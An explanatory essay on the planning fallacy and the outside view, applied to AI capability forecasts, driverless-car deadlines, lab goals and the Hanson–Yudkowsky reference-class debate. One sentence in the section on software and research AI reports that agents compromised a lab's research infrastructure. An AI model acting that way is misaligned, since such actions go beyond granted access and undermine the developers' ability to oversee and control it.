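# The planning fallacy applied to AI timelines and alignment schedules

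## What the planning fallacy is and how the outside view corrects it

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take, despite knowing that similar ones ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the bias and proposed a remedy in *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report for the US Defense Department's research agency that was published in 1979. In 2003, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo widened the definition to include underestimating costs and risks and overestimating benefits.

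Some people apply the planning fallacy to AI capabilities, arguing that they will arrive later than forecasters expect, as the products of ambitious projects usually do. Others apply it to alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits that their developers intend, and argue that this work will take longer than planned. Both arguments rely on research on student theses, power-station repairs and railways, so their strength depends on what that research found.

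### Why plans run late

A forecaster can use singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, and distributional information, which is knowledge of how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky observed that people rely on singular information and neglect distributional information. Scientists and writers underestimate how long their projects will take even with "considerable experience of past failures to live up to planned schedules", and engineers similarly underestimated repair times for power stations.

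The report's term for forecasting from the details of the case was the internal approach, which forecasters now call the inside view. In the external approach, now called the outside view, forecasters treat the case as one of many and look at how long such projects usually take. The past cases they use for comparison form the reference class.

The inside view underestimates how long a project will take partly because every step in the plan must go well. If a project has ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be on time, the chance that all ten are on time is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With twenty steps it is 36%. A planner who checks each step separately will see little risk, even though the whole plan has a large chance of running late. Real steps are rarely independent. If one strike can delay several of them together, the chance that all ten are on time is higher than 60%, though never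 higher than 95%. People are bad at judging such chances intuitively. In an experiment by Bar-Hillel, whose work Kahneman and Tversky cite on this point, most people preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw from a bag that was half red.

Planners who know this often add a margin for delay. Kahneman and Tversky thought these margins were usually too small because people adjust too little from their first estimate, an effect known as anchoring. In an earlier experiment, they had people watch a wheel of fortune spin and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

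In an anchoring experiment, a number from a spun wheel influenced people's estimates even though it was irrelevant, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The outside view avoids anchoring on the plan by starting from the record of other projects, so the planner doesn't need to guess which particular problems will occur.

### What the experiments found

The standard evidence comes from Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. They telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing an honours thesis and asked each for a best estimate of the submission date. They also asked for the dates if everything went as well as possible and as poorly as possible. The best estimates averaged 33.9 days and the worst-case estimates 48.6, but the students took 55.5 days on average. Fewer than a third met their best estimate,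 and fewer than half met even their worst case. The 55.5-day average understates how long the group took, because it leaves out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later.

Four groups of predictions about smaller tasks were wrong in the same direction, though sometimes by only a day. The averages in days include only finished tasks.

| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Done by predicted date |
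|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic projects due to be done within a week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Personal projects, such as fixing a bicycle | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School projects, predicted while thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer tutorial | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

In a 1995 study, the same three psychologists asked students for the dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date. *Planning Fallacy*, a popular essay on Read the Sequences, quotes the psychologists' verdict that the students' confidence "far exceeded their accomplishments".

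The think-aloud recordings fit Kahneman and Tversky's explanation. Of the thoughts students voiced while predicting, 71% were about their plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about possible obstacles. But students who mentioned past experience were not measurably more accurate, though there were too few of them for a strong test.

Buehler and colleagues therefore asked some students to consider their past experience when predicting how long the computer tutorial would take. One group recalled how early they usually finished assignments, and remained too optimistic. Another group also worked out what completion date that habit implied and described how this assignment might follow the same pattern. Their predictions and actual completion times both averaged 7.0 days. Individual forecasts were no more accurate, however, with a typical miss of 1.9 days, compared with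 1.8 for students who had received no prompt. The exercise had removed the average bias by making some students too pessimistic, which offset those who were still too optimistic.

### The five-step correction

Kahneman and Tversky did not advise forecasters to throw the inside view away. Their procedure blends it with the outside view, in proportion to how well people can predict the outcome in question. Their example is an editor forecasting the sales of a book:

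1. Choose a reference class. All hardcover novels would give plenty of data but are too varied, while the author's own earlier books are close matches but few. Books on the same topic may be the best compromise.
2. Estimate the average and the spread of outcomes in that class. Here the average is 4,000 copies.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from the details of the case. The editor likes the manuscript and expects 12,000.
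4. Assess predictability, the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, where 0 means that predictions are worthless and 1 that they are perfect. Without records, ask how often the editor could tell which of two manuscripts would sell more. If the answer is a share *p*, then 2*p* − 1 is a rough substitute, so 80% gives 0.6.
5. Move the intuitive estimate towards the class average: 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

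The forecast would be the class average if predictability were 0, and the editor's own figure if it were 1. The same arithmetic works for time. In a hypothetical case, a team expects to finish a project in 12 months, but projects in its class average 24. A predictability of 0.6 gives a corrected forecast of 24 + 0.6 × (12 − 24) = 16.8 months, and a predictability of 0.3 gives 20.4 months.

The formula is designed to correct estimates that are too extreme, rather than estimates that are too low across the board. The thesis students' predictions correlated strongly with the outcomes, at 0.77, because those who expected to finish late did finish later than the others. But for their averages, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks too short. If every team in the invented class estimates 12 months and the average project takes 24, then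 24 is the better forecast. To correct estimates that are all too low, another suggestion in the 1977 report is to forecast the overrun instead of the total, using the percentage by which such projects usually exceed their estimates. Novel products that have little else in common may still be comparable in how far their plans were off.

Kahneman and Tversky accepted the objection that their method almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. They replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly labeling many ordinary cases exceptional, which is usually a bad trade. They had found the procedure feasible in practice but wrote that it had "not been subjected to systematic evaluation".

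### Use in large construction projects

Governments later applied a version of the method, called reference class forecasting, to roads and railways. Britain's Department for Transport issued guidance on it in 2004. The department's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* explains that analysts compare the final costs and dates of past projects with the estimates made at each stage of approval. The typical overrun becomes an "uplift", a percentage added to new estimates. An uplift resembles the margin for delay that Kahneman and Tversky distrusted, but its size is based on past records rather than the planner's intuition about the project.

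An early use of the outside view was a 2004 review of a tram line in Edinburgh. The line's promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including a reserve. Using a reference class of similar projects, the review estimated that a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough, and £400 million an 80% chance. The tram opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices, so the review's estimates were closer than the promoters' but still far too low.

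Buehler, summarising the research for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, wrote that the technique has improved forecasts for large construction projects. Some sets of projects don't need this correction. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes one dataset with little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration. The 138 major schemes that England's national road company completed between 2001 and 2016 typically ran 2.4% over budget. Adding an uplift based on the worst-run megaprojects would have made the cost estimates for those roads too high.

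A sound forecast cannot rescue a badly run project. The transport ministry used the outside view to set the risk reserve for HS2, the high-speed railway running north from London, before committing to build it. The Institution of Civil Engineers article *Was HS2's estimate honest or just affordable* attributes the project's later problems to management failures, such as a lack of commercial skill, rather than to the maths.

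### Deliberate underestimates and overconfidence

Park, in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, points out that the outside view was meant to correct honest mistakes, but politics also puts pressure on the forecasts for public projects. A promoter may quote a low price or an early date to win approval without believing it. That is not the planning fallacy, and a better forecasting technique will not fix it, since the promoter may already have a more accurate forecast.

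Most of the laboratory evidence suggests that people sincerely believe their optimistic predictions. Buehler and colleagues told some students but not others that the study would check their accuracy, and both groups were equally optimistic. Students were on average 74% sure of meeting their dates for academic projects, and met 37% of them. Kahneman and Tversky also noted that people underestimate even when they are penalized for it. But Pezzo, Pezzo and Stone found in a 2006 experiment that the optimism vanished when people predicted anonymously, so a wish to impress may account for part of it.

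Overconfidence, which makes a forecast's range too narrow, is also distinct from the planning fallacy, which makes the forecast too optimistic. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, the true value should fall outside it 2% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky reported that it typically falls outside more than 25% of the time, on one side or the other. Someone overconfident about a completion date may therefore be surprised by an early finish as well as a late one.

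Their remedy for narrow ranges also starts from the reference class. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single case is the range for the class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the predictability. For the invented project, ρ is 0.6, which is fairly good, but the multiplier is 0.8, so the range narrows by only a fifth. If the middle 90% of projects in the class span 40 months, the forecast for this one should still span 32 months.

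### Other people's projects and unique cases

The bias occurs when people forecast their own work. Buehler and colleagues had 123 other students predict when members of the unprompted tutorial group would finish. These observers knew each person's own prediction, and also saw the person's thoughts while predicting, past record, or both. They predicted 8.5 days on average, while the people doing the task had predicted 5.5 and actually took 6.8. The observers therefore overestimated, and were no more accurate than the people doing the task. Past records would have misled those people too, because they remembered usually finishing about a day before a deadline but completed this assignment several days early. Observers who rely on past records will underestimate a task that takes longer than earlier ones did, and the psychologists did not conclude that observers always overestimate.

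The outside view also requires data on similar past cases. Kahneman and Tversky called some questions "essentially unique" because little or no relevant distributional information exists, which leaves the expert with only singular information. Their examples were the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. Rewording the question can sometimes help. For example, a forecaster can estimate a novel product's likely overrun instead of its cost, but only if there is a budget or a plan to overrun. A cure that nobody has scheduled has neither, and forecasters disagree over whether advanced AI is in the same position.

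## The argument that AI capabilities will arrive later than forecast

The argument for later dates treats advanced AI as one more project with a schedule. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People underestimate how long their projects will take.
2. AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated capability, are estimates of that kind.
3. Past predictions about AI ran late.
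4. So forecasters should move today's dates later.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far longer" to reach wide use than people imagine. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell wrote in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that self-driving cars and housekeeping robots had turned out to be "much harder than many people expected". Mitchell attributed this partly to a poor understanding of intelligence, which differs from a bias about schedules but also leads to forecasts that are too early.

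The experiments on students support the first premise, at least for people's own work. The other two are less secure.

### Early predictions about AI

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work a man can do". Machines still cannot do all human work in 2026.

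Douglas Hofstadter had computer chess in mind when he stated Hofstadter's law in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979): a complex task "always takes longer than you expect", even if you allow for the law. He wrote that people had once thought a machine champion was ten years away, and ten years later thought it was still more than ten years away. However, Hofstadter overestimated what chess required. He guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

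Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012) examined 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. If human-level AI always seems about twenty years away, the expected date must keep moving later, which supports the argument. But many of the 95 dates were still in the future in 2012, so the study couldn't measure how late a typical forecast would be. The paper also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

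Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* lists 44 failed predictions that 30 people made between 1950 and 2025. In 42 of them, the forecaster was too optimistic. One exception was Brooks, who expected the deep-learning era to end by 2020. This count is weak evidence of a general bias, because the list leaves out predictions that came true and includes only those whose deadline had passed by August 2026. Someone who expected a capability in 2050 and saw it arrive in 2025 would not appear. Such a list would contain mostly optimists even if forecasts were too early as often as they were too late.

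### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars allow a more exact test because car and taxi companies attached dates to their promises. Keenable's list includes three of the promises below: Lyft's, and Elon Musk's predictions of a coast-to-coast drive and a million robotaxis.

| Promise | Due | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, head of Tesla, in 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | 2017 | Tesla's cars still needed a driver to watch the road |
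| Musk in 2016: a Tesla drives itself from coast to coast | 2017 | Tesla had not made the trip |
| General Motors in 2017: robotaxis in large cities | 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise had postponed the launch |
| Musk in 2019: a million robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla had no robotaxis in service |
| Ford in 2016: robotaxis without steering wheels, in large numbers | 2021 | Ford had none in service, and its self-driving venture closed a year later |
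| Lyft in 2016: self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides | 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |

Waymo did launch a public driverless service around the time these companies had named. It began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), and opened driverless rides to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. Google co-founder Sergey Brin had said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to use the technology within five years, but it took eight.

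By September 2026, Waymo's service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). According to regulatory data, it completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California alone that month, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo has roughly 4,000 cars and reportedly wants 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*).

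Tesla is further behind and has kept missing its target dates. In July 2025, weeks after its first robotaxi rides in Austin, Musk said the service would probably reach "about half the population of the US" by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla's Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk's Outlandish Vision* (2026). By October he had cut the target to eight to ten cities, Longport reported. Tesla ended the year with service in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area.

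Early in 2026, Tesla promised to add seven cities by midyear. Electrek lists them as Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. Unsupervised rides began in Dallas and Houston in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026), though Electrek objected that people often supervised such rides from outside the car. The three Florida cities followed in July, a few weeks late. Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists Phoenix and Las Vegas as "preparations underway".

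In December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not tell whether this included miles with a human supervisor, and cited a crowd-sourced estimate of more than 1,300 vehicles in the fleet. The next day Musk told shareholders he was 99% confident that Tesla's driverless systems would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Students who were 99% confident that they would finish a task by a given date did so less than half the time.

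### Why driverless cars took so long

A car that handles ordinary traffic well may still fail in rare situations, such as when a police officer directs traffic by hand at a crash scene. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes rehearsing such events in simulations where the surrounding traffic reacts to the car. It calls gradual improvement of a driver-assistance system a "false summit", partly because a human supervisor may correct problems without anyone noticing them. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize this approach, since Tesla took it. But Tesla released its Autopilot driver assistance in 2015 and needed about ten more years to offer rides without a human supervisor in the car.

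The safety standard is also high. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that a physical system has no "reboot or reload or refresh" when the AI makes a mistake. The company therefore needs good evidence of safety before it removes the driver, and because serious crashes are rare, collecting that evidence on the road takes many miles. Waymo (2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had.

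Driverless cars need legal permission to operate, even if they are safe. Ehsan notes that each country sets its own rules, and insurers and courts must decide who pays when a driverless car crashes. Nine EU countries have approved Tesla's driving software, but only with a supervising driver. Most of Tesla's robotaxis operate in Texas and Florida, where Kothari says companies face fewer restrictions than in other states.

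Companies then expand one city at a time. Tesla lists testing, permits and training for emergency services among its preparations for a new city, and a larger service also needs more cars. In October 2026 Waymo covered only 24 square miles of Las Vegas. But expansion can speed up. According to Kothari, Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one year to drive the next 10 million.

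How late driverless cars were depends on what counts as arrival. A 2015 prediction that the public could hail a driverless taxi in at least one city by the end of 2020 would have been correct. Musk's 2015 prediction was about eight years late if Tesla's rides in Texas count, and has still not come true if "complete autonomy" means driving wherever a person can. Self-driving cars support Brooks's argument, which was about wide use, more than they support the claim that first working versions arrive late.

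### AI that works on software and research

Many AI timelines concern systems that do their work on a computer, where some of these delays are shorter or absent. Developers can offer a new model to customers in many countries on the same day instead of expanding city by city. A laboratory using a model for its own research may not have to wait for outside customers or regulators. Mistakes usually do less damage too, because a programmer can fix a faulty program and run it again.

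An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps, can be useful even if it needs occasional human help, as driver assistance is, but its developers may still have a long way to go before it can work alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August 2026, the agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday. But over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and limit further progress.

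Safety problems can delay software as well. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Computing power used for Astra experiments fell sharply, but experiments with other models offset about 85% of the drop, so the restriction mostly changed which models the researchers worked on.

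The comparison with driverless cars fits some AI forecasts better than others. An AI system that speeds up research inside one company is like a driverless taxi service in one city. A forecast that AI will take over most jobs is more like a promise of driverless cars everywhere, because the outcome also depends on law, liability and physical equipment.

### Company goals and outside forecasts

A laboratory's target date for its own work is a project estimate, so the planning fallacy should apply to it. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

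OpenAI met the first goal on time, despite the two-week pause in training. It announced the result on 6 September 2026 and defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition and graded the result. A stricter definition, such as finishing those tasks without human help, would have made the goal much harder to meet. OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date for the researcher and reports strong progress. Meeting an eleven-month goal is some evidence against a general tendency to miss deadlines, but the second goal is more ambitious and was given 29 months.

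Public targets may also be partly salesmanship. Ehsan writes that autonomy supports much of Tesla's market value of $1.68 trillion, which gives Musk a reason to name early dates whether or not he believes them. Either way, an outsider should discount such dates by an amount that depends on the promoter's record.

Forecasters outside the laboratories usually ask when anyone will build a system with a given capability. One success is enough to answer that question, whereas every step of a plan must go well. Suppose that five teams each have a 30% chance of succeeding by a certain date. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five fail is 0.7^5, or about 17%, so there is about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds.

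Real teams' chances of success are correlated because they use similar methods, buy chips from the same suppliers and may all run into the same scientific obstacle. Suppose there is a 40% chance of an obstacle that stops everyone, and that without it each of five teams has an independent 50% chance. Each team's overall chance is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 58%. If success depended entirely on one shared problem, five teams would have no better chance than one.

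Competition also makes the outside forecast less sensitive to each team's optimism. If each of the five independent teams has a 15% chance of success rather than 30%, the probability that at least one succeeds falls from 83% to about 56%. Halving each team's chance therefore reduces the overall chance by only a third. Self-driving cars followed this pattern. Ford, General Motors and Tesla all missed their dates, but Waymo was offering the public driverless taxi rides by the end of 2020.

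The planning fallacy is a bias in how people predict their own work, so the claim that independent forecasters' AI timelines tend to be too early needs separate evidence. These forecasters can still be too optimistic, especially if they rely on the laboratories' own dates.

### How much later

Suppose that the argument is right about a particular forecast. It still gives no figure for the correction, and past cases suggest very different ones. For OpenAI's second goal, which had a schedule of 29 months from October 2025, the date depends almost entirely on the comparison:

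| Past case | Actual time as a multiple of the forecast | Date for the automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research intern | 1.0 | March 2028 |
| Students' honours theses | 1.6 | Autumn 2029 |
| Computer chess champion | 4.0 | Mid-2035 |

None of these is an obvious choice. The intern is a single success by the same company, and the theses were small projects of a familiar kind. Simon made his chess forecast when computers were far weaker and few people worked on AI. Averaging the three multiples would produce an answer that looks precise, but it wouldn't make any of the comparisons more suitable.

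A forecaster may also have taken the outside view already, for example by moving a laboratory's target of 2028 to 2031 because technology projects often slip. Anyone who then moves the 2031 date later for the same reason counts the evidence twice. If recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too late, as many for 2025 and 2026 were, a correction based on them would move the date earlier.

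## Forecasts that AI progress outran, and the dispute over which past cases count

Many recent forecasts made the opposite error from the planning fallacy, predicting slower AI progress than occurred. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares predictions by several groups with what happened over 18 months. Superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it.

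Todd, who writes about AI, also underestimated progress. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of several hundred very hard maths problems, would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most other forecasters had expected even lower scores.

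Todd gives two reasons for these misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster pace would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, the same rate of progress will later take it from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 12%.

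Revenue forecasts were also too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2026, but the total had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, projected annual revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. But most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, and Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

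### Famous problems in mathematics

The largest miss was in mathematics. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. The median answer was about 2054. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that in the previous year's survey, researchers had put such a solution 27 years away, or about 2050.

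AI solved two Millennium problems in 2026. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine notes that the solution relied heavily on a strategy that two mathematicians had developed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. It is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

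Other forecasters had expected this sooner than the surveyed researchers, though still too late. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium problem by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), the median date from 17 forecasters was December 2035. The Metaculus question was stricter, since the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish the result. The Riemann proof would not count because Alpöge guided Claude through the early part of the work. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

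These long-range forecasts are a biased sample. By 2026, a prediction for 2054 could have been proved too late but not too early. Keenable's list of missed deadlines has the opposite bias. Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid this problem because they can turn out too high or too low.

### Forecasts that were close or too early

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey of 421 people who predicted, between late November 2024 and 20 January 2025, how AI would develop by the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI later compared their median answers with what happened.

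| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
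| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were almost exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on the other two. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. On three of the five tests, more than 80% of these ranges contained it, so there was little sign of the overconfidence that Kahneman and Tversky described. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

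Timing partly explains the accuracy. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which greatly raised the record on FrontierMath. People who answered before the announcement underestimated progress on that test, and those who answered afterwards slightly overestimated it. The respondents were also unusually bullish. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, but this half did not forecast the research tests any more accurately than the others.

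Company leaders were the main group in Todd's comparison that predicted progress too early, and they were only slightly off. When they promised a result within six months, six to 18 months would have been a good forecast.

That loosely matches the psychology experiments, in which people predicted completion dates for their own tasks that were too early and observers predicted dates that were too late. But the match proves little, partly because AI researchers also build these systems, yet their predicted date for a famous maths problem was about 28 years too late. Company leaders see unreleased models, which should improve their forecasts, but they also benefit from saying that results will come early, which may distort those forecasts. The groups also answered different questions. If progress had slowed in 2025, the superforecasters might have been right and the leaders badly wrong, without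 any change in how either group made its forecasts.

### Revisions in both directions

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote *AI 2027*, has moved its forecast dates both later and earlier, with the move in 2025 being later. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that the group's first model left out the growing difficulty of finding improvements in AI, and that including it moved the dates one to two years later. Over the same year, forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) from July 2031 to November 2033. Definitions of AGI vary, but it usually means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do.

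Wiblin attributes the wider change of mood partly to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. They had become much better at maths and programming, but these gains did not carry over to practical jobs such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds of their improvement seemed to come from giving them more time to think, and it would be too expensive to keep increasing that time at the same rate.

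In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had previously estimated that the length of the programming tasks AI could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, and newer data suggested 4 to 4.5 months. By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

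A larger revision followed in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish, had given a 50% chance of reaching that point before 2029.

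If these forecasters were consistently too optimistic, their dates should have kept moving later, as the date for a computer chess champion once did. A reader who saw the dates slip in 2025 and added a further delay would have moved away from the estimates the group published afterwards. But the revised forecasts could also be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up as low as 1.3, and the 2027 date could slip too.

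Ajeya Cotra's influential "biological anchors" model of 2020 also put AGI too late by current estimates. It estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and arrived at a date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces most of the error to the model's assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200%.

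Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They also warned that too few forecasts have been settled to check how reliable any of these methods is. Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI itself, so the evidence that forecasters underestimate the pace of AI progress comes from forecasts about test results, revenue and the solving of individual problems.

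### Whether advanced AI has a reference class

To apply the outside view to AGI, a forecaster has to decide which past cases resemble it. In 2005, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list about whether this is possible. They were discussing Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), which describes a team that set out to write a high-school course on decision-making. The members expected to need 18 to 30 months, but they took eight years. After making these estimates, one of them had recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years.

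In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), Yudkowsky accepted that example because other teams writing school courses were an obvious reference class. He argued that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI, and that people usually choose an analogy after deciding what they want it to show. Hanson had proposed a class that would include even unprecedented events. A researcher could collect past predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented, then count how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why one should prefer that class to all predictions about technology, or to predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled the cases, so the researcher would have to decide which ones belonged and would tend to remember those that suited the argument.

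In a reply with the same title, Hanson (2005) cited the article's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when useful comparisons exist. He argued that detailed reasoning about a case is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple statistical formulas often beat expert intuition. But that evidence comes mostly from fields with many settled cases, and the collection of predictions Hanson proposed did not exist. Kahneman and Tversky had themselves accepted that some questions are "essentially unique".

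Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2010 in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he called such disputes "reference class tennis". Each side answers the other's reference class with one that favours its own conclusion. His example was the idea of an AI that rapidly improves itself:

- A commenter compared it to past beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had supposedly come true, and dismissed it.
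- Hanson compared it to the rise of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought faster growth. He projected that the economy would next double every week or two.
- Yudkowsky's own choice was the origin of life and the start of human design, which suggested that anyone expecting things to continue much as before would be far too conservative.

Yudkowsky did not think his own comparison settled the matter either. He thought the outside view works when the new case differs from past cases no more than they differ from each other, as with a student's successive homework assignments. Otherwise, he preferred to reason about causes and accept vague predictions. Hanson replied that he himself had debated those causes at length and had never tried to end the discussion. He also asked for the track record of the concepts Yudkowsky relied on, such as "intelligence" and "self-improving".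 That request is fair, because people can choose a causal story to suit a conclusion as easily as they can choose a reference class.

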